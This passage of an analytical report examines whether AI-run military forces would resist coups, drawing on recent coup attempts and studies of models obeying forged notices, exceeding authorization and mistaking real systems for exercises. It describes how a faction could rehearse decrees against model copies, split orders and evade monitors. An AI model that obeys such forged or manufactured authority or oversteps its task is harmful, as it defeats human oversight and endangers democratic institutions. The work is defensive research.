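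Cho's doubt is harder to reproduce because it rested on a sense that soldiers do not carry legislators out of a parliament, not on a legal argument. A designer could turn that into a limit on the content of orders, but only after thinking of it. Cho arrived at it within about a minute, in a situation nobody had trained him for, though he still sent troops to the building and kept some of them there.

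The planners also told all of these officers little. At 10:05 p.m. Lee told Cho to treat the muster as a surprise exercise. About six hours before the declaration, two generals had agreed at a fast-food restaurant to head an investigation unit. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that a court acquitted both in October 2026. The judges thought the two were leaders in name only and had not known the unit's real task. A faction that can hide its purpose from a general can also hide it from a machine, probably more easily if it controls the machine's sources of information.

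### A medal and an indictment

In September 2025 the South Korean state gave Cho a medal for defending constitutional values. Eleven months later a special counsel indicted him for taking part in the insurrection.

The first special counsel chose not to charge Cho, reasoning that he had quickly undone the unlawful situation he had created and had helped bring martial law to an early end. On August 24, 2026, the second special counsel charged him with sending counter-terrorism troops to the Assembly and relaying an unlawful order to them, according to 최 (2026), in *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*. Cho has testified that he passed on Lee's revised order, which was to clear a path through the crowd when the special forces brought the members out. The special counsel also alleges that after the vote Cho told the soldiers near the bridge to go in and remove people. The same round of indictments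 included Hong Jang-won, a deputy intelligence chief who had testified that Yoon told him to help with arrests and that he did not do so. Hong is accused of having his staff set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police.

Legal scholars disagree about Cho. Choi Jung-hak, a law professor, told 한겨레21 that Korean precedent, set in the case of a student whom police tortured to death, requires officers to disobey illegal orders. Choi thinks holding the troops back could reduce Cho's blame but could not by itself exempt him from investigation.

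On October 30, 2026 the court acquitted the two generals from the restaurant and six other commanders who had complied. *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄* (최, 2026) reports the court's reasons. One brigade commander had sent troops to the election commission with instructions to stop anyone from removing the servers. The judges held that he might have believed an urgent order from above was lawful, and that the instruction did not look illegal on its face. Another officer had asked for a legal review, objected to his superior several times and told his soldiers not to enter the building. The special counsel's team objected that judges should consider what a commander understood over the whole night, not only when the first order arrived.

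An officer in a similar position next time will therefore know that compliance can lead to 12 years in prison or to an acquittal, and that partial refusal can lead to a medal and then a trial. This uncertainty may make officers more cautious, which is good for the legislature, but it may also teach them to do nothing until they know who has won. An AI force would not wait for this reason, since it does not fear prison, but it would also lack one of the few deterrents that a plotter's promises cannot remove.

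### Brazil, December 2022

Yoon issued his declaration before he knew what his officers would do, but Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, asked first. He had lost the October 2022 election and was due to leave office at the end of the year. On December 7, according to the *Timeline of the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot*, he showed a draft decree to the defense minister and to the three service chiefs he had appointed. It would have declared a state of defense and a state of siege, Brazil's two forms of emergency rule, and created a commission on the "regularity" of the election. Witnesses told the federal police that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, put his forces at Bolsonaro's disposal. The army and air force commanders testified that they had rejected the plan, Lawfare reports.

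A related draft turned up at the home of Jair Bolsonaro's former justice minister, Anderson Torres. It would have used a state of defense to annul the election result and accused the electoral court of abusing its power, according to *2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot*. Torres said the draft was not legally viable.

He was probably right about the annulment, but a rule-bound force might still have acted on the rest. Under Brazil's constitution, the president declares a state of defense first and sends it to Congress within 24 hours, and Congress then has ten days to decide. A force that checked only for a signed decree would have had a valid order from its commander for up to eleven days. A better one would have checked whether a state of defense permits each order, and it does not permit overturning an election.

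Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who led the case, concluded that the plan did not advance because the army commander would not support it, according to Newsday. On September 11, 2025, a Supreme Court panel sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and 3 months. Garnier received 24 years and Walter Braga Netto, a general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, received 26, according to Labour Solidarity's *Brazil’s Supreme Court Sentences Bolsonaro to 27 Years for Attempted Coup*. One of the five judges voted to acquit Bolsonaro, and the court rejected a further appeal in December, according to The Jakarta Post's *Brazil court rejects new Bolsonaro appeal against coup conviction* (2025). That month the court also convicted five more people, including a retired army general, according to Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025).

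Verfassungsblog's *Bolsonaro's Conviction* (2025) argues that the judges gave the armed forces too much credit. The two commanders who refused did nothing to stop the plot. Of the 34 people the prosecutor general charged, 24 were military. The armed forces had helped to spread distrust of the voting system, and Bolsonaro's supporters camped undisturbed in front of army headquarters before the attack on government buildings in January 2023. On this reading, the armed forces helped for years, declined to join at the decisive moment, and may choose differently next time. The objection is fair, but on December 7 a plan with a draft decree and a willing admiral still stalled because a general refused to join.

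The Brazilian commanders refused the decree but did not report it. Human officers rarely report their own president, but designers could require an AI force both to refuse and to report, for instance by having it automatically send any rejected decree to the legislature.

### The theory that the army may arbitrate

Bolsonaro's supporters had a legal theory as well as a decree. Article 142 of Brazil's constitution gives the armed forces the task of guaranteeing the constitutional powers (the three branches of government) and, when any branch requests it, law and order. Some lawyers and officers took this to mean that when the branches clash, one of them can call in the armed forces to settle the dispute. According to Verfassungsblog, this reading spread through pamphlets, banners and social media until it became the constitutional justification for the plot.

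In the cost model, the theory turns "any of them" into an OR rule, which a president can satisfy alone. It also gives the force more discretion than any obedience rule discussed so far, because the force itself would decide which branch had overstepped.

The full Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory in April 2024, in a lawsuit that had been pending since 2020. The full court had not yet ruled when Bolsonaro showed his generals the draft, so the commanders who refused did so while the legal question was formally open. A machine that deferred to the highest court on contested readings would have had no ruling to follow. The delay also left officers who wanted to believe the theory free to believe it, which is a reason to settle such questions before a crisis.

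### Peru, where the same article worked once

On December 7, 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, ruling by decree and reorganizing the courts. Article 134 of Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only if it has censured or denied confidence to two cabinets, and Congress had not done so. Within hours, the armed forces and the police cited the article in a joint statement and said they would not comply with acts against the constitutional order. Congress removed Castillo the same afternoon, and the police arrested him.

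A rule-bound force would have done the same, perhaps faster, because the law required a specific number and the count fell short of it. The officers' judgment and the legal text led to the same result, so the case gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Peru's Congress had denied confidence to one cabinet in 2017. On September 30, 2019, President Martín Vizcarra's government asked for a vote of confidence over how Congress chose judges for the Constitutional Tribunal. Congress chose a judge before it voted, then granted confidence a few hours later. Vizcarra declared that by going ahead with the choice, Congress had in fact denied confidence a second time, and he dissolved it. Congress responded by suspending him and swearing in the vice-president, Mercedes Aráoz.

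That evening, two people claimed to be Peru's president. The chiefs of the armed forces and the police met Vizcarra, and his office published a photograph of them together. Aráoz gave up her claim the next day. In January 2020 the Tribunal upheld the dissolution by four votes to three.

A machine that counted recorded votes would have found one denial and one approval, rejected the dissolution, and possibly gone on to obey Aráoz. The Tribunal later upheld the dissolution by four votes to three, so the machine would have been on the wrong side. The generals sided with Vizcarra within hours, and their choice held. Vizcarra was popular and Congress was not, so it is hard to tell whether the generals read the constitution well or simply backed the more popular politician. Their photograph with him settled a question that the law had left open, and in 2022 Castillo may have hoped for the same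 support.

### How narrow the duty to refuse is

Soldiers are rarely legally required to do what Cho or the Brazilian generals did. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* explains that a soldier in the United States may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while in Germany an order must also respect human dignity and be "of use for service". The German test therefore covers an order's purpose. Closing a parliament at the request of a politician who is about to lose a vote serves no military purpose, whatever decree comes with it, so a German soldier would seem to have better grounds for refusing than an American one.

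Australia has the narrower kind of rule. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* explains that, under the statute, members of the forces escape liability for obeying an unlawful order if they did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unlawful. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if it falls within the superior's professional competence and is not manifestly illegal, but they must ask for clarification if it is ambiguous. The duty to disobey therefore depends on soldiers being aware that an unlawful order might come and being willing to enquire. Walker-Munro adds that there may be more time to question an order outside combat. Soldiers are therefore more likely to have that time in a coup than in a battle, though a faction will insist that its order is urgent.

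A faction manufactures legal authority so that its orders won't look plainly unlawful. Soldiers may presume that an order backed by a decree or ruling is lawful, and the more convincing the paperwork, the weaker their legal duty to question the order. This presumption allowed the Korean judges to acquit a brigade commander who had been told only to guard some servers.

Grimal and Pollard also want military AI to be able to refuse orders. Their system would put each order through several independent checks, including one for whether it was driven by revenge, self-preservation or some other human flaw, and would reject an order that is legal but mistaken. This goes much further than a rule-bound force, because the system would examine the commander's motives. But Grimal and Pollard focus on the law of war, and their most extreme scenarios involve nuclear launches. An order to block the entrance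 to a parliament harms no civilian and would pass most tests written for the battlefield.

### What soldiers say they would do

In a poll of 818 active-duty US service members by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts, 80% understood their duty to refuse illegal orders (UMass Amherst, 2025). *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025) reports that just over 40% gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common example, given by 26%, was harming civilians. Another 15% named other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops.

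In one of the lab's experiments, 69% of troops who were asked about it first said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reports. Troops who had first answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders were much more likely to refuse. In another scenario, explicitly reminding troops that shooting civilians breaks international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. The survey's director, Charli Carpenter, calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would really refuse, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

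The results bear on coups only indirectly, because the examples respondents gave most often concern violence, and a well-prepared seizure of power may involve very little. But the effect of question order suggests that refusal depends heavily on whether somebody has just raised the question of legality, as the legal directors did in Seoul. Reminding a machine of the law before every order is easy, but a faction could give an order to people when they had no chance to think.

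### Officers as plotters and bystanders

The strongest objection to relying on officers is that they are usually the ones who carry out coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled a standard dataset, counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. In most of the cases described so far, from Madagascar to Myanmar, the army either led the takeover or was its main support. Machines that act only on official paperwork would at least never start a coup themselves.

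When others start a coup, most officers are slow to take sides. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on a global dataset and interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana. Singh argues that officers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side that the others will join, rather than the stronger side or the one they prefer. Plotters therefore seize a radio station early and announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them. Success rates fit this account. Generals are much better placed than the lowest ranks to shape what everyone expects, and their attempts succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for attempts from the lowest ranks.

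The July 20, 1944 plot against Hitler followed the same pattern. Major Remer deployed his battalion before checking his orders, and most district commanders waited for news. If Singh is right, much of what looks like conscience in these cases is a guess about who will win. The Brazilian army commander may have thought the decree illegal, unlikely to work, or both. Officers who wait can help a legislature that acts quickly, as South Korea's did, but they are no help once a faction seems likely to win.

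A rule-bound AI force would not join a side just because it was winning, so a false broadcast could not come true by persuading the machines that one side had won. But human officers would know what the machines had been told to obey. Once a faction held the right document, every officer could predict the machines' obedience and would have good reason to fall in line. The court ruling or decree would then play the same role as the radio announcement in Singh's account.

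### Disagreement as a brake

The strongest argument for human officers is that they do not all decide alike. Suppose a plan needs five units, and each commander has an 80% chance of obeying doubtful papers. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Five machine units that run the same check on the same papers all obey or all refuse, so if each has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is also 80%. The plan therefore fails far more often with humans, even though each unit is equally likely to obey. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the cost model.

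Officers' independent judgment does harm when a single unit is enough to start a coup. If each of 100 commanders independently had a 1% chance of attempting one in some period, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. In Madagascar one unit, CAPSAT, started the takeover that the court then approved. Disagreement among officers therefore protects best against a plan that needs many units to cooperate, such as shutting down a capital with hundreds of legislators in it, and least against a small, fast one.

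Commanders are also less independent than is assumed in the sum, since by Singh's account they watch one another. Still, each refusal in Seoul gained time independently of the others. Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters, Cho held back an order for the last 20 minutes before the vote, and the 1st Corps stayed at its base. On the available record, none of them knew about the others. Probably no single delay would have been enough.

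A faction can prepare for this by choosing commanders in advance. If it replaces the five officers with others who would obey 95% of the time, the chance that all five obey rises from 33% to 77%, almost as high as for the machines. The lawyers who objected in Seoul would have been among the easiest to replace, as Hegseth's firing of the top US military lawyers suggests. But a purge takes time, other people notice it, and the person doing it can misjudge how candidates will behave in a crisis, as Bolsonaro did with two of his three service chiefs.

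## How current AI systems judge claims of authority

Bolsonaro had to ask his service chiefs to find out that two of them would refuse. A faction could test an AI force more quietly. If the force runs on a model that companies also sell, or on a closely related one, the faction can show a draft decree to a private copy a thousand times and revise it after every refusal. The results will depend on how such models judge people and documents that claim authority.

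The systems described so far only look up a ruling in a register or match a signature to a key, and they take no account of soldiers in the courtroom. Current models could do more. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the method of legal interpretation as a design choice. An AI system could apply a law's text, or it could consider the law's purpose. A system that considers purpose might ask, as a good officer would, why the court ruled at midnight and where the chief justice is now. Kolt and colleagues doubt that present systems can do the moral reasoning that the most ambitious version of this approach requires, but they expect improvement.

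The evidence on how models handle doubtful authority comes from file systems, office tasks and simulated appeals, and none of it tests a military force. The nearest military experiment, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), had three older models act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, and the civilian harm they accepted rose as the crises went on. These results are a good reason to keep such models away from target lists, but the experiment did not test whose orders the models would accept.

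### Claims of rank and plausible reasons

The simplest way to claim authority is to say who you are. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the claim from the replies.

Claude declined to set a test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT set one but said that good answers would show knowledge without proving identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote their own tests, graded the answers and accepted the claimant. The answers combined public documentation with general engineering knowledge. Mistral had asked for the name of an undisclosed dataset, although it had no record to check the reply against.

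The mistake went no further in these conversations. When asked, Qwen and Mistral said the new status brought no extra access and no looser safety rules. Llama began to claim that it could see its own internal settings, some of which did not fit the computer it was running on, but it still refused to hand over passwords or keys. An AI force might not separate accepting a claim of authority from acting on it, since accepting a caller as the defense minister is usually the last step before obeying. The study gives one outcome per model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. A force that insists on signed orders does not need to identify people by questioning them. The temptation to do so would come when the usual channel is down and a unit has to decide whether the voice on the radio belongs to its commander.

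Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a less direct route, through the notes an AI agent keeps in its memory. The agent managed files and had a tool that could delete them all. Leong planted a forged official notice ordering a deletion, next to a note asking the agent to preserve the files. The agent's general instructions did not forbid deletion. With one fixed wording of the notice, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the deletion tool in all 150 trials.

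Tests of 50 varied wordings on 29 models gave much lower rates, but the rates depend heavily on what counts as obeying. Leong's rule, fixed in advance, counts only deleting the protected folder itself, which the models did in 1.2% of trials on average. The figure is 12.9% if deleting a larger folder that contains the protected one also counts, and 20.2% if any deletion does. An earlier version of the study reported that one model recognized the forgery nearly every time and obeyed it anyway. The October 2026 revision withdraws that finding because the keyword count behind it had mostly picked up sentences in which the model denied seeing any sign of forgery.

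Leong gave ten models a casual deletion request from a colleague who claimed no authority but explained that the folder held old scratch files. All ten complied, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. Six obeyed the colleague more often than the forged official notice, including two Claude models that never obeyed the notice. Nothing prohibited deletion in this version, so complying was not clearly wrong, but the results suggest that the models were responding more to the stated reason than to the sender's rank.

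GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern more sharply. It never obeyed a notice full of capital letters and talk of overrides. It obeyed 81% of the time when a calm maintenance notice mentioned approval through the normal channels, 84% of the time when the request included no claim of authority, and every time when the wording implied that others had already agreed. The model seems to have learned what an attack usually looks like, not how to check authority. Coup decrees are mostly dull legal prose, so a faction would have no reason to use the style the model rejects.

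A routine-looking instruction also worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted Leong's other rewordings. The model deleted the files in 69% of trials when the instruction appeared as the third item in an ordinary list of chores. The people who had newspaper stories removed from Google used much the same method, burying the stories in long lists of web pages for a judge to sign.

Telling a model to be suspicious helps, but not reliably. Leong asked models to examine the forged notice before acting. With one version of this instruction, GPT-4.1-mini voiced doubts in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. A longer version ended by telling the model to go on with the user's request, and with that version it voiced no doubts and deleted files in all 150 trials. Such instructions can also make a model distrust genuine material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a harmless maintenance note untrustworthy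 in all 150 trials. American troops were also more willing to refuse a nuclear order after being asked about unlawful orders, but a faction could exploit too much suspicion to stop a force from following genuine orders.

An officer who questions a claim of authority gives an impostor the chance to answer. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 35 tasks containing security traps, some of them based on false identities. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs when the agent worked alone and in 41.1% when it also dealt with a simulated user. The two settings differed in several ways, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference. Still, tests in which a model reads one document and decides probably make models look safer than they would be in a crisis, when they might be talking to someone claiming to be a minister's aide.

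### What a check outside the model can stop

Leong's remedy is to take the question of authenticity away from the model. Each legitimate note carries a code computed from its text and a secret key, and a separate program tests the code before the note reaches the model. A second program guards the deletion tool and lets a call through only if a permit covers the files in question. Leong ran 1,350 trials of this arrangement with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 300 of them the requests were legitimate. The rest went as follows:

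| What the attacker had | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged, altered, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The program rejected every record before the model saw it |
| A validly signed record, but no permit to delete | 150 | Models attempted deletions in 105 trials, and the program refused them all |
| A validly signed record and a permit for different files | 108 | Models attempted deletions in 74 trials, and the program refused them all |
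| A validly signed record and a permit covering the target | 42 | Models deleted files in 31 trials |

Leong acknowledges that the first three rows are less impressive than they look. The checks follow fixed arithmetic, so the trials show that the programs work as designed, not that they would survive a clever and persistent attacker. One freshness test wrongly accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future until Leong fixed it. A simpler version of the permit check, which only compared folder names, would have allowed all 34 attempts to reach forbidden files through a shortcut placed inside the permitted folder. Similarly, an order to AI forces could name a permitted building that has a back door into the parliament.

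In the last row, a trusted program took in an attacker's text, signed it as usual and passed it on. The permit was real, and nothing malfunctioned. Computer scientists call such a go-between a confused deputy, because it has genuine authority but someone else steers it. General Park An-su was in a similar position in Seoul, where he acted on a genuine appointment and decree.

Models also exceed their authority when nobody is deceiving them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent did more than its user had asked, and expanded them into 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but in the process posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left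 such actions possible because an agent may be able to do things it has no permission to do.

The study ran every task with four recent models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort). Agents overstepped about as often when the extra action did direct harm as when it did not. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

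These were short office and household tasks, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often a robot battalion would exceed its orders. The pattern of exceeding orders matters more than the rate. Machines given a lawful, limited order to guard the entrances to a parliament could go on to clear the building because they treat that step as part of the job. A faction might then need valid papers only for the first, innocent part of its plan.

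Agents that asked the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the others. This is an association, and the agents that asked may have differed in other ways. Asking also worked well because the simulated user was always available and always honest about the limits of the task. The person a military machine asks may be unreachable, as Myanmar's president was on the morning of the coup, or may belong to the faction and would then quickly approve the action.

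### Strict readers of law

Some evidence suggests that models apply legal rules more strictly than judges do. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the description of the defendant invited sympathy and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not precedent, while GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was influenced by precedent but not sympathy.

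Prompting did not change this. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two lightly edited, lists some of the attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but set them aside as legally irrelevant. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner described a further comparison in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In a complicated case about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without error. Posner was not entirely reassured, because law students read law in the same rigid way and few people want them as judges.

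A model that reads the law strictly has advantages as a guard. A colonel's popularity would not sway it, though in Peru in 2019 it would probably have backed the losing side. Strict reading also does not mean accepting whatever the register shows. The sympathetic facts in the war crimes case had no legal weight, but coercion of the judges by soldiers would matter a great deal, because a coerced ruling is legally defective. Posner and Saran's result therefore does not show that a model would ignore coercion. But the model would first have to learn of the coercion, and a faction would keep it out of the written record.

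The results are also hard to reconcile with Leong's. A model acting as a judge ignored a defendant's moving story, yet systems from the same broad family deleted files because a colleague gave a plausible reason. The most likely explanation is that the model judging the appeal was given a clear rule to apply, while the file agent had no rule on the point. If so, models apply explicit law strictly but are easily swayed where the law has gaps, which makes authority conditions with gaps the most open to abuse. SocioHack found that models are already fairly good at finding such gaps.

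Reading for purpose can also go badly wrong. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played the controller of an elevator. Its rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The model learned that an earlier passenger had spoken of a virus outbreak and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, the model acted on this rumor and locked them in to keep them safe. It let them out later, after hearing that some time had passed. Protection is also the pretext for holding the legislators in the opening example. This was one conversation with an early model, but the rule was the broad, well-meaning sort that is supposed to leave room for judgment.

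He and colleagues also had a panel of models judge whether behavior complied with the same written rules, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. The models disagreed, especially when the rule was ambiguous. Rewriting the rule to remove the ambiguity brought their judgments significantly closer together, as did telling the models which method of interpretation to use. For most purposes agreement is an improvement. In an armed force it also creates a risk, because if every model reads a rule the same way, a faction that studies the rule can be confident how all of them will apply it.

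### When someone tells the machine that it is an exercise

On the night of martial law in Seoul, General Lee told Colonel Cho to treat the muster of his troops as a surprise exercise. A faction could tell an AI force the same thing, and four accidents in 2026, along with earlier testing, suggest how the force might respond. Anthropic published an assessment of the accidents in September 2026. Its models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies and had been told they had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, they did have access, and they broke into real systems.

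Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. To reach its target, it uploaded a malicious package to the public library most programmers use to install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation. It explained away signs that the internet was real and treated security companies scanning its package as part of the exercise.

Anthropic then tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real. Researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. The copies read 79% of the items as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for 1% of its actions. In other tests, the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays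 in which the model acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped taking that route only when the researchers added a line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders lost much of their effect within a few steps. At varying points before a harmful step, researchers inserted a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before the harmful step, 55% when there was one step in between, and 40% when there were three. A content limit that depends on the machine recalling an instruction from the morning may therefore be weak by the afternoon, after hours of the machine's own activity.

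Two other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but took it to be part of the exercise, because it could reach the company and the name matched. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so authority did influence it once something raised the question. An internal research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company's name. That was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. When its instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the same model took it every time, within four steps of losing its original target. Soldiers usually have some such option, if only to report a difficulty and wait.

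Using a second AI system to monitor the first may not help. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors and the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have caught the incident.

Anthropic stresses that the models ran without those safeguards, stayed on their assigned task and never tried to hide anything. Newer models also did better in a simulated copy of the incident, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the false premise in these cases was an accident, and evidence from the real internet kept contradicting it. A faction that wanted its machines to mistake a real operation for a drill would try to control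 the later evidence as well.

### Ten copies of one commander

In the earlier example of five commanders, every unit had to obey. Suppose instead that a faction needs only seven of ten units to accept a false order, and that each commander has a 30% chance of accepting it. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least seven accept is about 1%. If they are copies of one AI system and all decide alike, the chance is 30%.

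| Chance that any one commander accepts | At least seven of ten accept, deciding independently | At least seven of ten accept, deciding alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% |

Independent decisions by commanders protect the state when each commander is more likely than not to refuse. Once the chance of accepting passes about 0.73, independence helps the faction, because a few refusals no longer matter. Identical machines are about thirty times more dangerous than people when the forgery is clumsy, but slightly safer when it is convincing (the bottom row), because they still have a 10% chance of all refusing together.

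Copies of a model do not always behave alike. Leong found that GPT-4.1, under matching conditions, obeyed in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 16 of 74 on another. GPT-5.4 obeyed a forged notice in every trial in July 2026 and in none in August, although the test's wording had also changed. An army would presumably avoid this variation by fixing the version it uses, but some randomness would remain because models usually choose their words partly by chance, as Anthropic's replays show.

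That randomness protects less than disagreement among officers does, because a faction can rehearse on its own copy of the model, while rehearsing on ten colonels would alert some of them. In Leong's study, an automated attacker that revised its wording with another model's help needed at most 50 queries to find a text that always defeated GPT-4.1-mini's strongest written defense. The same approach failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. Where rehearsal succeeds, it moves all ten copies from the top row of the table to the bottom row at once.

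Copies of the same model can also judge differently because of their earlier work. The fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognized real systems that another instance did not, because that instance had already been working for hours. A newly arrived unit might therefore refuse an order that a unit deep in the operation accepts. Networked machines that share one picture of events would lose the benefit of a new arrival's fresh judgment.

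Human commanders are not fully independent either, because they watch one another. Suppose that half the time all ten make the same decision in response to one announcement, and otherwise each decides alone. If the chance of accepting is 0.3 in either case, the probability that at least seven accept is about 16%, roughly halfway between the probabilities for independent officers and identical machines.

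## Rule designs that make triggers harder to manufacture

Designers can change those odds, because they decide how many commanders a force has, what each commander sees before deciding, and which orders the machines will refuse no matter who gives them. Torges describes three kinds of safeguard, which nuclear states developed for weapons that a handful of people control. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits the damage from one compromised post by restricting how much of the force it can reach and by avoiding weaknesses that all units share. Soundness of command is a check on the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting units lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

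Digital signatures and well-guarded keys provide integrity and stop most forgeries. Coerced rulings and staged emergencies produce genuine documents, so most of the protection against them has to come from containment and soundness.

### Showing approvers an order's real effects

In the opening example, the minister's order described closing the parliament as protection for its members. If the force had needed a second official's approval, that official would probably have read the same description.

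Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, studied this weakness in AI agents that ask permission before they send money or delete files. They argue that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already have a similar requirement that the code a payer enters be tied to the amount and payee the payer sees.

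In the main test, 15 current language models from nine companies acted as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless but slightly unusual requests, seeing either only the agent's own description of the action or a card that a separate program had built from the actual command. In one attack, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an address it controlled. All 15 models approved this from the description and refused it from the card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card. The best model caught only 52% from the description, while the worst caught 90% from the card.

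The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the card and none when given the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text where a real message would be. The models treated that text as suspicious. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

For a military order, the card might state that the machines will block every exit of a building with 280 legislators inside. This would help most against a real commander or aide who hides an order's purpose from the people who must approve it. It would also make ignorance a weaker excuse. With such a card, the Korean brigade commander who was told only to guard some servers might have refused, or might have been harder to acquit.

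However, software can work out exactly what an email will do, but it would have to forecast some of the effects of sending a battalion into a city. A faction inside the ministry could tamper with the forecasting program. The proof that Kodathala and colleagues give for their system also assumes that the page shows the card accurately. Even if the card is accurate, an approver who belongs to the faction will approve the action.

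A faction could also make each request look ordinary. With the card, the models did worst, at 88%, on attacks that swapped in a plausible value, such as a slightly different amount. In another part of the study, splitting a large payment into small ones always worked unless the system also limited the total. A takeover could be split up in the same way, into separate orders to close a street, guard a gate and escort some buses, so an approver needs to see all the orders so far as well as the latest one.

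The volume of requests is another problem. When an agent flooded a simulated human approver, it got a harmful request approved 45–60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests. Military staff face large volumes even when no one is trying to overwhelm them. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. Kodathala and colleagues tested no human approvers, so their figures show how much current models gain from better information, and a tired officer might gain less.

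### Dividing the force

Forethought suggests two ways to keep any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group, so that a general could command many weapons only through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups could operate together but require approval from several people, with bigger changes of objective requiring more approvers.

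How much the first method helps depends on how much of the force a coup needs. Suppose, for illustration, that ten officers command equal parts of the force and each independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot. With a single commander, the risk would be 10%.

| Parts the plot needs, out of ten | Chance that enough officers join |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Dividing the force is dangerous if one part can seize the capital alone, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Each part therefore has to be small, and most should be too far away to reach parliament quickly.

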